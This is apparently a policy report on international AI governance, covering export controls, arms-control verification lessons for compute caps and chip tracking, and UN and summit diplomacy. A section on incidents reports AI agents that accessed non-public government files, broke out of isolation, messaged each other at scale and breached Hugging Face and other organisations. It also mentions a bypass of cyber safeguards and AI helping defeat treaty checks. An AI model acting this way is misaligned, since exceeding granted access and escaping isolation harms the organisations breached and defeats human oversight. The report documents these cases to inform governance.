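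The countries that use Chinese AI are more China's customers than its allies. Al Majalla reports that China's trading partners in Africa and Asia favour its cheap open-weight models. These models spread Chinese technology widely but give Beijing little control, because a downloaded model keeps working whether or not the user's government cooperates with China. Selling chips and cloud services would give Beijing more control, but Huawei makes too few chips to supply many countries. Beijing may also be reconsidering its openness, as Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials were thinking about restricting foreigners' access to some of the country's most advanced AI.

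Many governments avoid choosing between the United States and China. The Gulf states make access to American chips a central topic of their talks with President Trump, while other governments accept dependence on one or both leaders to have AI at all. Malaysia hosts data centres full of American chips and appears to have been a route for smuggling them to China. Such countries would not belong to either bloc in a two-bloc negotiation. If Washington and Beijing reached an agreement, they would have to win these governments' cooperation one at a time, probably by offering chips.

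### What governments can make developers do

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that a government letter received at 5:21 that afternoon ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice. An American official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

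Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around the safeguards against using Fable 5 for cyberattacks. The company argued that the method revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find, but it complied. Two weeks later Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI, meanwhile, had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers because the government asked it to.

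The episode showed that the American government can, within hours, stop a leading developer from offering a model, but the legal basis was much less certain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes how Commerce regularly notifies companies by private letter that they need a licence for a particular export, usually of chip technology to specific Chinese buyers. No previously known letter had covered all foreign nationals.

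Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two other ways in which the order was new. Commerce treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, where an earlier rule had covered only the model's weights (its parameters). It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought Commerce did not yet have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

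The order restricted who could use two finished models, but the more serious limitation for a treaty partner is that export law gives the government no obvious power to stop a company from training a new one at home. In 2023, President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on military supplies, that made developers report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump established a review of new models before release in June 2026, and six companies signed an accord on audits and internal controls that September, but both are voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. In October, Jay Clayton, who leads the federal task force on AI, was still considering whether to make developers report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

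The US government has firmer authority over chips, which have long been subject to export controls. The November rule extended those controls to data centres that serve Chinese companies and dropped the earlier control on model weights. The government could therefore promise to restrict who receives hardware with some confidence that courts would uphold the restrictions. To keep a promise to pause training, it would probably need a new law or the companies' consent. Consent may be possible, since Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. But a foreign government would find it hard to accept a secret letter to one company as proof.

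China's government has broader formal powers and faces fewer constraints from courts. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content and security rules, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can order a service to stop. The rules exempt models that companies don't offer to the public, so they don't directly govern the training of a secret frontier system either. But the government rarely relies on a single statute. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company co-founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was to begin. State-owned firms also finance and build much of the country's AI infrastructure, which gives officials influence over compute.

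The main doubt about China is therefore whether its leaders would want to use this authority against companies they rely on to catch up. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a Chinese developer had defied its government or acted with its quiet permission.

The European Union has the most explicit law on frontier AI but the fewest frontier developers. Under its AI Act, companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and require it to withdraw the model from the European market. An international agreement would need powers like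 these. However, most of the companies concerned train their models in the United States or China, and although the Commission can keep those models out of a market of 450 million people, it cannot stop the companies from training new ones.

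## Whether an AI agreement could be checked

A government that can order its developers to stop training a model still has to convince its rivals that the training has stopped. Whether it can do so may matter more than the number of powers involved. Among the historical forums, whether compliance could be observed came closest to distinguishing the successes from the failures, and in the group-size model, slow detection of violations can do more harm than a large membership. Inspections are the obvious way to speed up detection, but governments have often refused them.

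### Why governments keep inspectors out

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains the refusal with a model of two states. (Vaynman later co-wrote the proposal for an AI cartel.) State B can build weapons in secret, and state A can respond by building its own, imposing sanctions or attacking. All of this is expensive, so both would gain from a deal in which B stays unarmed and A offers it better terms in their dispute. B must also decide whether to allow monitoring. Without it, A has only its own spies and satellites. Monitoring makes A more likely to catch B cheating, but may also show A things that would help it in a war, such as where B's forces are weak.

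A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, A must be likely enough to catch B cheating that B would lose by trying. Under the security requirement, A must not learn so much that it would rather exploit its knowledge than keep the deal. If A needs more access to detect cheating than B can safely give, no deal is possible, even though both would be better off with one.

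Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret programme costs B 1 unit a year and has a 10% chance each year of producing a weapon worth 100 units. Cheating then gains B an average of 9 units a year. But B loses the deal, which is worth 20 units to it, if A catches it cheating or the weapon appears. For B's expected loss to outweigh the 9 units, A must have at least a 39% chance each year of detecting an unfinished programme. If the programme has a 20% chance of success each year, A needs a 94% chance. Now suppose that any access giving A more than a 60% chance would also show it how to win a war. A deal can then work with the slower programme if A's access gives it between a 39% and a 60% chance of detection, but no level of access works with the faster one.

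Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The other state would see any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. This qualifies the worry that a brief but decisive lead in AI would make any agreement impossible. Such a lead makes detection more urgent, but a deal is impossible when inspections good enough to detect cheating would weaken the inspected state's security too much.

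Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The most disputed sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Saddam had weapons to hide. Inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and this failure contributed to the invasion of 2003.

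Britain, by contrast, had reason to fear in the 1930s that inspectors would reveal how low its stocks of war material had run. The Admiralty was relying on other countries not to know. If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. Inspection itself was feasible, since the Allies had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War.

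Negotiators eased the trade-off between verification and secrecy in the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. They then proposed access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Inspectors also had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recount that they did so by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

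Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their military resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. The narrower inspections were much safer than those first proposed, and the new leaders also considered the remaining risk less serious than their predecessors had. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) gives such changes a central role and argues that uncertainty created by domestic politics can enable arms control. The trade-off thus depends partly on leaders' judgement, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether a government fears inspection or simply dislikes the deal.

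### Technologies that are hard to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes two features of a technology that worsen the trade-off between inspecting closely and protecting secrets. The first is that its military and civilian versions can be hard to tell apart, so inspectors need to look more closely. The second is that it can have many uses across the armed forces and the economy, so a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies by these two features. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 episodes in all.

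| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. Agreements relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology. Intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons, drones and modern spacecraft. Almost no agreements |

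They call the last of these categories the "dead zone". The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification mechanism. Nuclear technology falls outside the dead zone because it is isolated from a country's other military secrets, so West Germany could let inspectors in even though it worried about industrial espionage.

Limits on spacecraft became hard to verify during the 1970s, because a vehicle that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it wasn't a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might solve the problem but would disclose too much. Yet in June 1979, between two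 of these attempts, the same governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems will probably look alike unless inspectors can examine their inner workings, and so many weapons and products will contain AI that few governments would allow such inspections. They call the obstacles "insurmountable" and suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, although governments could then respond only after the damage is done.

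This verdict goes beyond Vaynman and Volpe's evidence. Their 24 technologies are all weapons or vehicles that carry weapons. They deliberately left out components and technologies that only make weapons better, and they describe AI as that kind of enabling technology. The dead zone also contains only five episodes, so one or two successful agreements would change the pattern.

The verdict also assumes that an agreement would have to separate military AI from civilian AI. A cap on all large training runs would not need to, because it would apply whatever the model was for. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers in the 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have removed the need to tell military ones from civilian ones. The cost to the economy would have been enormous, however, and a low cap on AI training would raise the same objection.

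How easily a frontier AI agreement could be checked depends on what it limits. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing nuclear material, which happens slowly in a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into a weapon, which can be done quickly and could be hidden at many military bases. Training a frontier model resembles producing nuclear material because it takes thousands of chips and a lot of time, while adapting a finished model for cyberattacks is more like turning the material into a weapon.

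Inspections could expose secrets in both cases, because a data centre may hold customers' data and models worth stealing. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a country with a free press whose inspected sites belong to civilian firms. This describes the United States better than China, so China may see more danger in the same inspection.

### What nuclear inspections suggest

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful, partly because he considers only the training of models on large numbers of specialised chips. He reviews three kinds of nuclear verification. States that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and international inspectors measure it and watch the sites. The United States and Russia declared their missiles to each other and checked the declarations with satellites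 and visits. A network of 300 stations monitors shock waves and samples the air to detect nuclear tests.

The strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure. This is encouraging, but undetected violations would not appear in the record, and only a few attempts to cheat are known. Weaker systems have failed. International inspectors originally concentrated on the sites that states declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb while under inspection.

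Baker's main lesson is that strong systems grew out of weak ones. Inspectors of civilian nuclear programmes started with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. He therefore recommends setting up an incomplete system for AI early, with legal powers that governments can extend when they have the political will. Engineers would also need to develop ways of checking a chip without exposing the data on it.

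Baker thinks that, with that preparation, the difficulties would be no worse than those states managed in the nuclear case. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers disclosed their missile bases, so there are precedents for revealing where a data centre is. He roughly estimates that direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear inspections.

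However, the gradual approach took decades, and AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. A working system can also end for political reasons. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START expired in February 2026. It was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and one of the strongest systems Baker describes.

### Checking data centres, chips and training runs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that developers used their declared computing power as they claim, and that nobody is doing undeclared work at a known or hidden data centre.

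The most direct way to check declared work is to repeat some of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes this method among its proposals. A developer would keep records of a training run, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts to see whether the results matched. If 5% of the records were false and inspectors reran 50 equal parts, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one false record. If 1% were false, the chance would be about 40%. This method cannot reveal a training run for which the developer supplied no records.

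Other proposals would record what the chips do. Security features inside a chip could log its activity for confidential analysis, but owners might have to replace chips whose features were not secure enough. Engineers could also fit existing data centres with separate devices that intercept data passing between chips or measure the chips' power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture a cluster's network traffic in a way that both sides could trust. The design is schematic, and the gateway would collect raw evidence for others to check.

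The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also limit how fast chips can calculate or exchange data, so that they could run finished models but not train large new ones. Monitors outside a building could look for clues in its power use, heat and network traffic. According to the draft, nuclear inspectors already use round-the-clock surveillance, and governments continuously monitor other kinds of private facility.

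| Method | State of development | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies | Long used for missiles | What the chips inside a building are doing |
| Declarations, cameras and inspectors | Routine at nuclear sites | Secret sites, unless someone supplies a tip |
| Sensors for power, heat and traffic | The sensors exist; using them for an AI treaty is a proposal | The exact purpose of the computing |
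| Security features in chips | Some chips have them; using them for an AI treaty is a proposal | Older chips, and chips nobody declared |
| Network taps and gateways | The treaty versions are designs | Undeclared chips |
| Limits on speed and connections | Proposal | Training methods that need little communication between chips |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Proposal | Small falsehoods and undeclared runs |

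The verification methods that have long been used against determined governments were designed for other technologies. No treaty yet limits large training runs, so no state has had a reason to defeat the newer methods.

Hidden data centres are the largest gap in verification. If a treaty banned training runs of more than 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, about 10,000 H100 chips could finish a banned run in a month. This assumes that training achieves 40% of an H100's maximum speed of roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 660,000 chips have been smuggled into China. If the limit were a hundred times higher, a cheater would need about a million chips to finish in a month, and these would be much harder to hide.

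Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about nuclear weapons. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads change the military balance less. For AI, though, a higher limit lets developers legally build more capable models. As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given capability. A treaty meant to prevent that capability would have to lower its limit over time, and each reduction would make cheating easier to hide.

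*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, which it considers very hard to find. Tracking should work better for new chips, since TSMC makes almost all the leading ones, but several hundred thousand existing chips are probably already unaccounted for. Inspectors would also have to decide which chips count as AI chips and whether many small sites could combine to train one model. The paper adds that a highly capable AI system might help a cheater defeat the checks, and that mechanisms to resist this could be very difficult to build.

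None of the hardware methods shows whether a model is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, observe that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can independently confirm. No equivalent measurement can reliably reveal a harmful AI system before it does harm. Researchers are studying models' internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. A treaty that banned a dangerous ability would depend on solving this problem, but a treaty that limited computing power would not.

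### Developing the checks together

Rivals would have more reason to trust a monitoring device if they had both helped to design it. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped arms control talks progress. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined whether rivals could safely work together on AI in a similar way. They compared four areas of safety research and found that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for joint work.

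They considered the risks that joint research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, leak secrets or let someone plant a hidden weakness in shared software. Even some safety work carries these risks. Training models on human feedback, for instance, makes them safer but also more capable. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require information that governments keep secret.

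Rivals have shared sensitive safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. American and Chinese AI researchers also have working relationships to build on. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers.

Bucknall and colleagues assess only the risks of cooperation and don't claim to have found the best areas for it. Joint work on verification is risky because a government that helps design a device also learns its weaknesses. But a device that works only while its design is secret would be a poor basis for a treaty, so rivals may have to accept that risk.

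### Finding out what has happened

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least a month later, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

A larger incident came to light faster. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a test of cyberattack skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported after an investigation that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during faulty tests going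 back to April.

METR could count the messages because records of them existed, but nobody had used those records to stop the agents in time. A gateway that stored a data centre's traffic for later inspection could fail in the same way if it kept evidence of a violation but nobody looked for it.

These incidents matter less for a cap on training than for rules about behaviour, the alternative that Vaynman and Volpe suggest, because a company would hardly overlook a training run that occupied thousands of its own chips for weeks. Rules about behaviour would require a government to know what its companies' systems had done abroad, when the companies themselves may not know. Other incidents may have gone unnoticed, and the incident channel that the United States and China plan can pass on only what one of them has already discovered. A rival may also mistake an honest failure to notice for a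 cover-up, much as Washington misread Iraq's behaviour.

### What governments say they would accept

In late May 2024, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held a closed workshop for delegates from states in every UN regional group. Ioana Puscas's report for UNIDIR, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective* (2024), does not name the states. Participants suggested incident reports and a way to signal that an AI system had behaved unexpectedly. They also scored a list of possible measures from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for expected impact.

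| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Bring experts together to raise awareness of AI risks across disarmament bodies | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Share good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold unofficial exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Support civilian research on AI safety | 3.3 | 2.8 |
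| Agree on the worst risks and on principles for particular uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on confidence-building for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates rated national strategies and civilian research higher for acceptability than for impact. A state can do both alone and with little political difficulty. Agreeing on the worst risks scored highest for impact but only middling for acceptability. Puscas suggests that this measure put some delegates off because it implied a political commitment. Military talks, which required only discussion, scored well on both.

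New bodies had the least support, although some delegates scored a new safety forum highly. Puscas thinks other delegates may have worried that a new body would duplicate existing work and that small delegations lack the staff for another set of meetings. She warns that a larger group of states might have answered differently, so score differences of a tenth or two probably mean little.

None of the measures in the survey would have let foreigners inspect a data centre, so the results cannot show whether governments would allow it. The closest question was about how states check that new AI weapons are legal. Funding training for the reviewers scored 3.3 for acceptability, while publishing general information about a state's own review procedure scored 3.0. Puscas suggests that governments may be less willing to disclose their own processes than to help others build theirs. A description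 of a legal procedure also reveals far less than an inspection would.

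## AI forums open to many states

Delegates at UNIDIR's workshop rated new forums lowest for acceptability, but governments have set up several. Since 2023 they have held four large summits on AI and three on its military uses, and the United Nations has created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue open to all its members. All of these forums meet, and most have produced a text, but none has yet required a government or a company to give up something it wanted to do.

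### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain invited governments and AI companies to Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. The United States and China both signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but they agreed to little more than further talks and research. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before release. Both agreements were voluntary, but the second was more practical.

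| Summit | Main subject of the text | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations | Refused | Signed |
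| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, growth and trustworthy AI | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed |

The most specific promises in Seoul came from companies. Sixteen developers, including Zhipu AI from China, agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below that level. Four more joined later. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty had a published policy at the end of 2025. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a policy, but they have much more trouble telling whether it would hold back a profitable model, since each company sets its own limit and largely judges for itself whether a model exceeds it.

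The Paris summit widened the agenda to include access, work and the environment. The United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and said too little about national security. The United States signed again in New Delhi, where the declaration relied on voluntary initiatives, although Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said at the same summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

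The list of signatories grew from 28 countries to more than 80 as the AI summits moved away from catastrophic risk. The summits mainly lost their focus on frontier AI, rather than trading depth for breadth, since the Bletchley declaration was already shallow. They did produce one lasting result, the International AI Safety Report. Governments at Bletchley commissioned this review of the research, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led both editions.

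### The UN's panel and its Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel's 40 experts review existing research and publish an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but do not tell governments what to do.

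By the time the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, the United States had turned against the project and demanded a recorded vote. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The American delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and repeated the group's demand that developing countries have a fair part in shaping the rules.

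The UN vote was 117 to 2, and 72 of the 193 members did not vote. One of the two states that voted against holds nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute. Supporters of the Baruch Plan had a similar problem in 1946, when they won the vote without the state they most wanted to restrain.

The Dialogue gives every government an equal seat and lets companies and civil society take part. Its organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group that put capacity-building (help with the skills and resources to develop and use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first.

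The Dialogue's first session was held over two days in Geneva in July 2026. In September its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their own 18-page summary, which states did not negotiate. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes substantive agreement harder. The second session, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, is supposed to move towards "common understandings" on priorities, which would still be several steps short of a commitment.

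### Military AI and autonomous weapons

Governments discuss military AI in separate forums, with less success. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. Sixty-one endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did. None of these texts was binding. The A Coruña text was somewhat more concrete than the others, which may have put some governments off.

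The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, began in 2014, before any of the summits. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has been in force since 1983 and restricts weapons that are especially cruel or indiscriminate. Its parties banned blinding lasers in 1995.

A review conference failed to agree on limits in 2021. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that Russia did not want to commit itself in advance and the United States preferred a non-binding text. The next review conference, in November 2026, also ended without agreed limits. About 100 states wanted binding rules, and seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. After an all-night session, delegates agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible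 accord by 2028. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026.

Accounts differ on which states obstructed binding commitments. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's report, mostly blames Russia for using procedural objections to stall the talks from the first day. In this version, American delegates sought a compromise but avoided a binding treaty. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, while China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

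The Convention has 128 parties, and any of them can block a decision. If each had a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, all 128 would consent about 28% of the time. Real objections aren't random, however. Russia has no company among the leading frontier developers, so a bargain between the United States and China would not have removed Russia's veto.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. A treaty would also be hard to verify, because a drone that waits for a human's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. Such weapons therefore fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

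### The Security Council hears from the companies

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. On 23 September the Security Council held a meeting on frontier AI. The Council had first discussed AI in 2023, but the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) identifies this as its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France, which held the Council presidency, argued that AI was a matter of peace and security because it was spreading dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry.

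Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a licensing system for frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted governments that answer to their voters to set standards for measuring capabilities, assessing risks and safeguards, and reporting incidents. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, he also warned that people could lose control of AI, or that one person, company or country could use it to impose its will on the rest.

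*AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents.

Bengio's request is the most demanding because a licensing authority can refuse a licence. Most of what Altman and Amodei proposed would give governments more information about frontier models without giving anyone the power to stop one. Altman's and Amodei's companies already test their models and might find common standards cheaper to meet than newer competitors would. That is a reason not to treat the companies as neutral witnesses, though it doesn't make the standards a bad idea.

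Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, by contrast told the Council that the greatest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between strong states and everyone else. A licensing system that kept the best models in a few hands might make that inequality worse.

Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He argued that people cannot effectively regulate a technology they do not yet fully understand, according to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026). Bengio in effect replied that the dangers were already real and that no country could handle them alone. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Because the United States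 opposed any global regulator, nobody tested how much foreign inspection China would accept.

The meeting was a briefing, not a negotiation. The Council cannot impose limits on the United States or China in any case, because both have vetoes. Two days later, the United States announced that the two governments had agreed, without the Council's involvement, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

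### Singapore's convention and the Bridgetown appeal

On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He offered no draft or timetable, though headlines called this a proposal. He also suggested that the world might need an institution to set technical standards for AI, as the International Telecommunication Union and the IAEA do in their fields. He thought it was too late to call for a halt because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*.

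A framework convention sets out principles and institutions first and leaves the hard obligations to later agreements. The precedents are mixed. The 1985 ozone convention did not limit CFCs, but the Montreal Protocol did about two and a half years later. The 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol, whose targets applied only to industrialised countries and which the United States never ratified. Framework conventions start with many states and add commitments later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended roughly the opposite, starting with a few committed states that gradually admit others. In the ozone case, American producers already expected strict rules at home, and AI companies do not yet appear to face equivalent pressure.

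The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November, two days after the talks on autonomous weapons broke up. Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, "within the next year", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. In their appeal at the end of the summit, he and his hosts asked states only to begin discussing such a framework.

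Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists the framework's elements as shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the framework beforehand as neither a treaty nor a regulation. It would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems. It is unclear who would carry out the independent oversight, or what would happen if a developer refused to cooperate.

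The organisers had not planned to negotiate an outcome. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. The organisers hope for initial pledges of about $3 billion for a fund to help poorer countries with AI, but have named no donors. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the campaign will depend on his successor.

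Gill told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that Bridgetown was one step in a longer process. The second Global Dialogue meets in May 2027, Switzerland hosts the next AI summit in June, and Britain hosts the G20 in December. Guterres's one-year deadline falls just before the G20 meeting.

### Why so little has followed

The table applies the four levels of "workable" to each forum.

| Forum | Does it meet? | Have members agreed? | Do they comply? | Will it last? |
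|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, since 2023 | Four times so far | On general texts; the United States and China both signed two of four | Twelve of twenty companies published policies; states promised little | Next summit planned for June 2027 |
| UN scientific panel | Since 2026 | It reviews research and does not negotiate | No obligations | Members' terms run to 2029 |
| Global Dialogue | Once so far | No | No obligations | Second session planned for May 2027 |
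| Security Council on frontier AI | Once so far | No | No obligations | No fixed schedule known |
| Military AI summits, since 2023 | Three times so far | On non-binding texts, the last with far fewer signatories | Hard to tell | Uncertain |
| Autonomous weapons talks, since 2014 | Regularly | Only on principles and on further talks | No binding limits | Mandate runs to 2028 |
| Bridgetown summit | Once | On nothing beyond the hosts' appeal | No obligations | Meant to feed the 2027 meetings |

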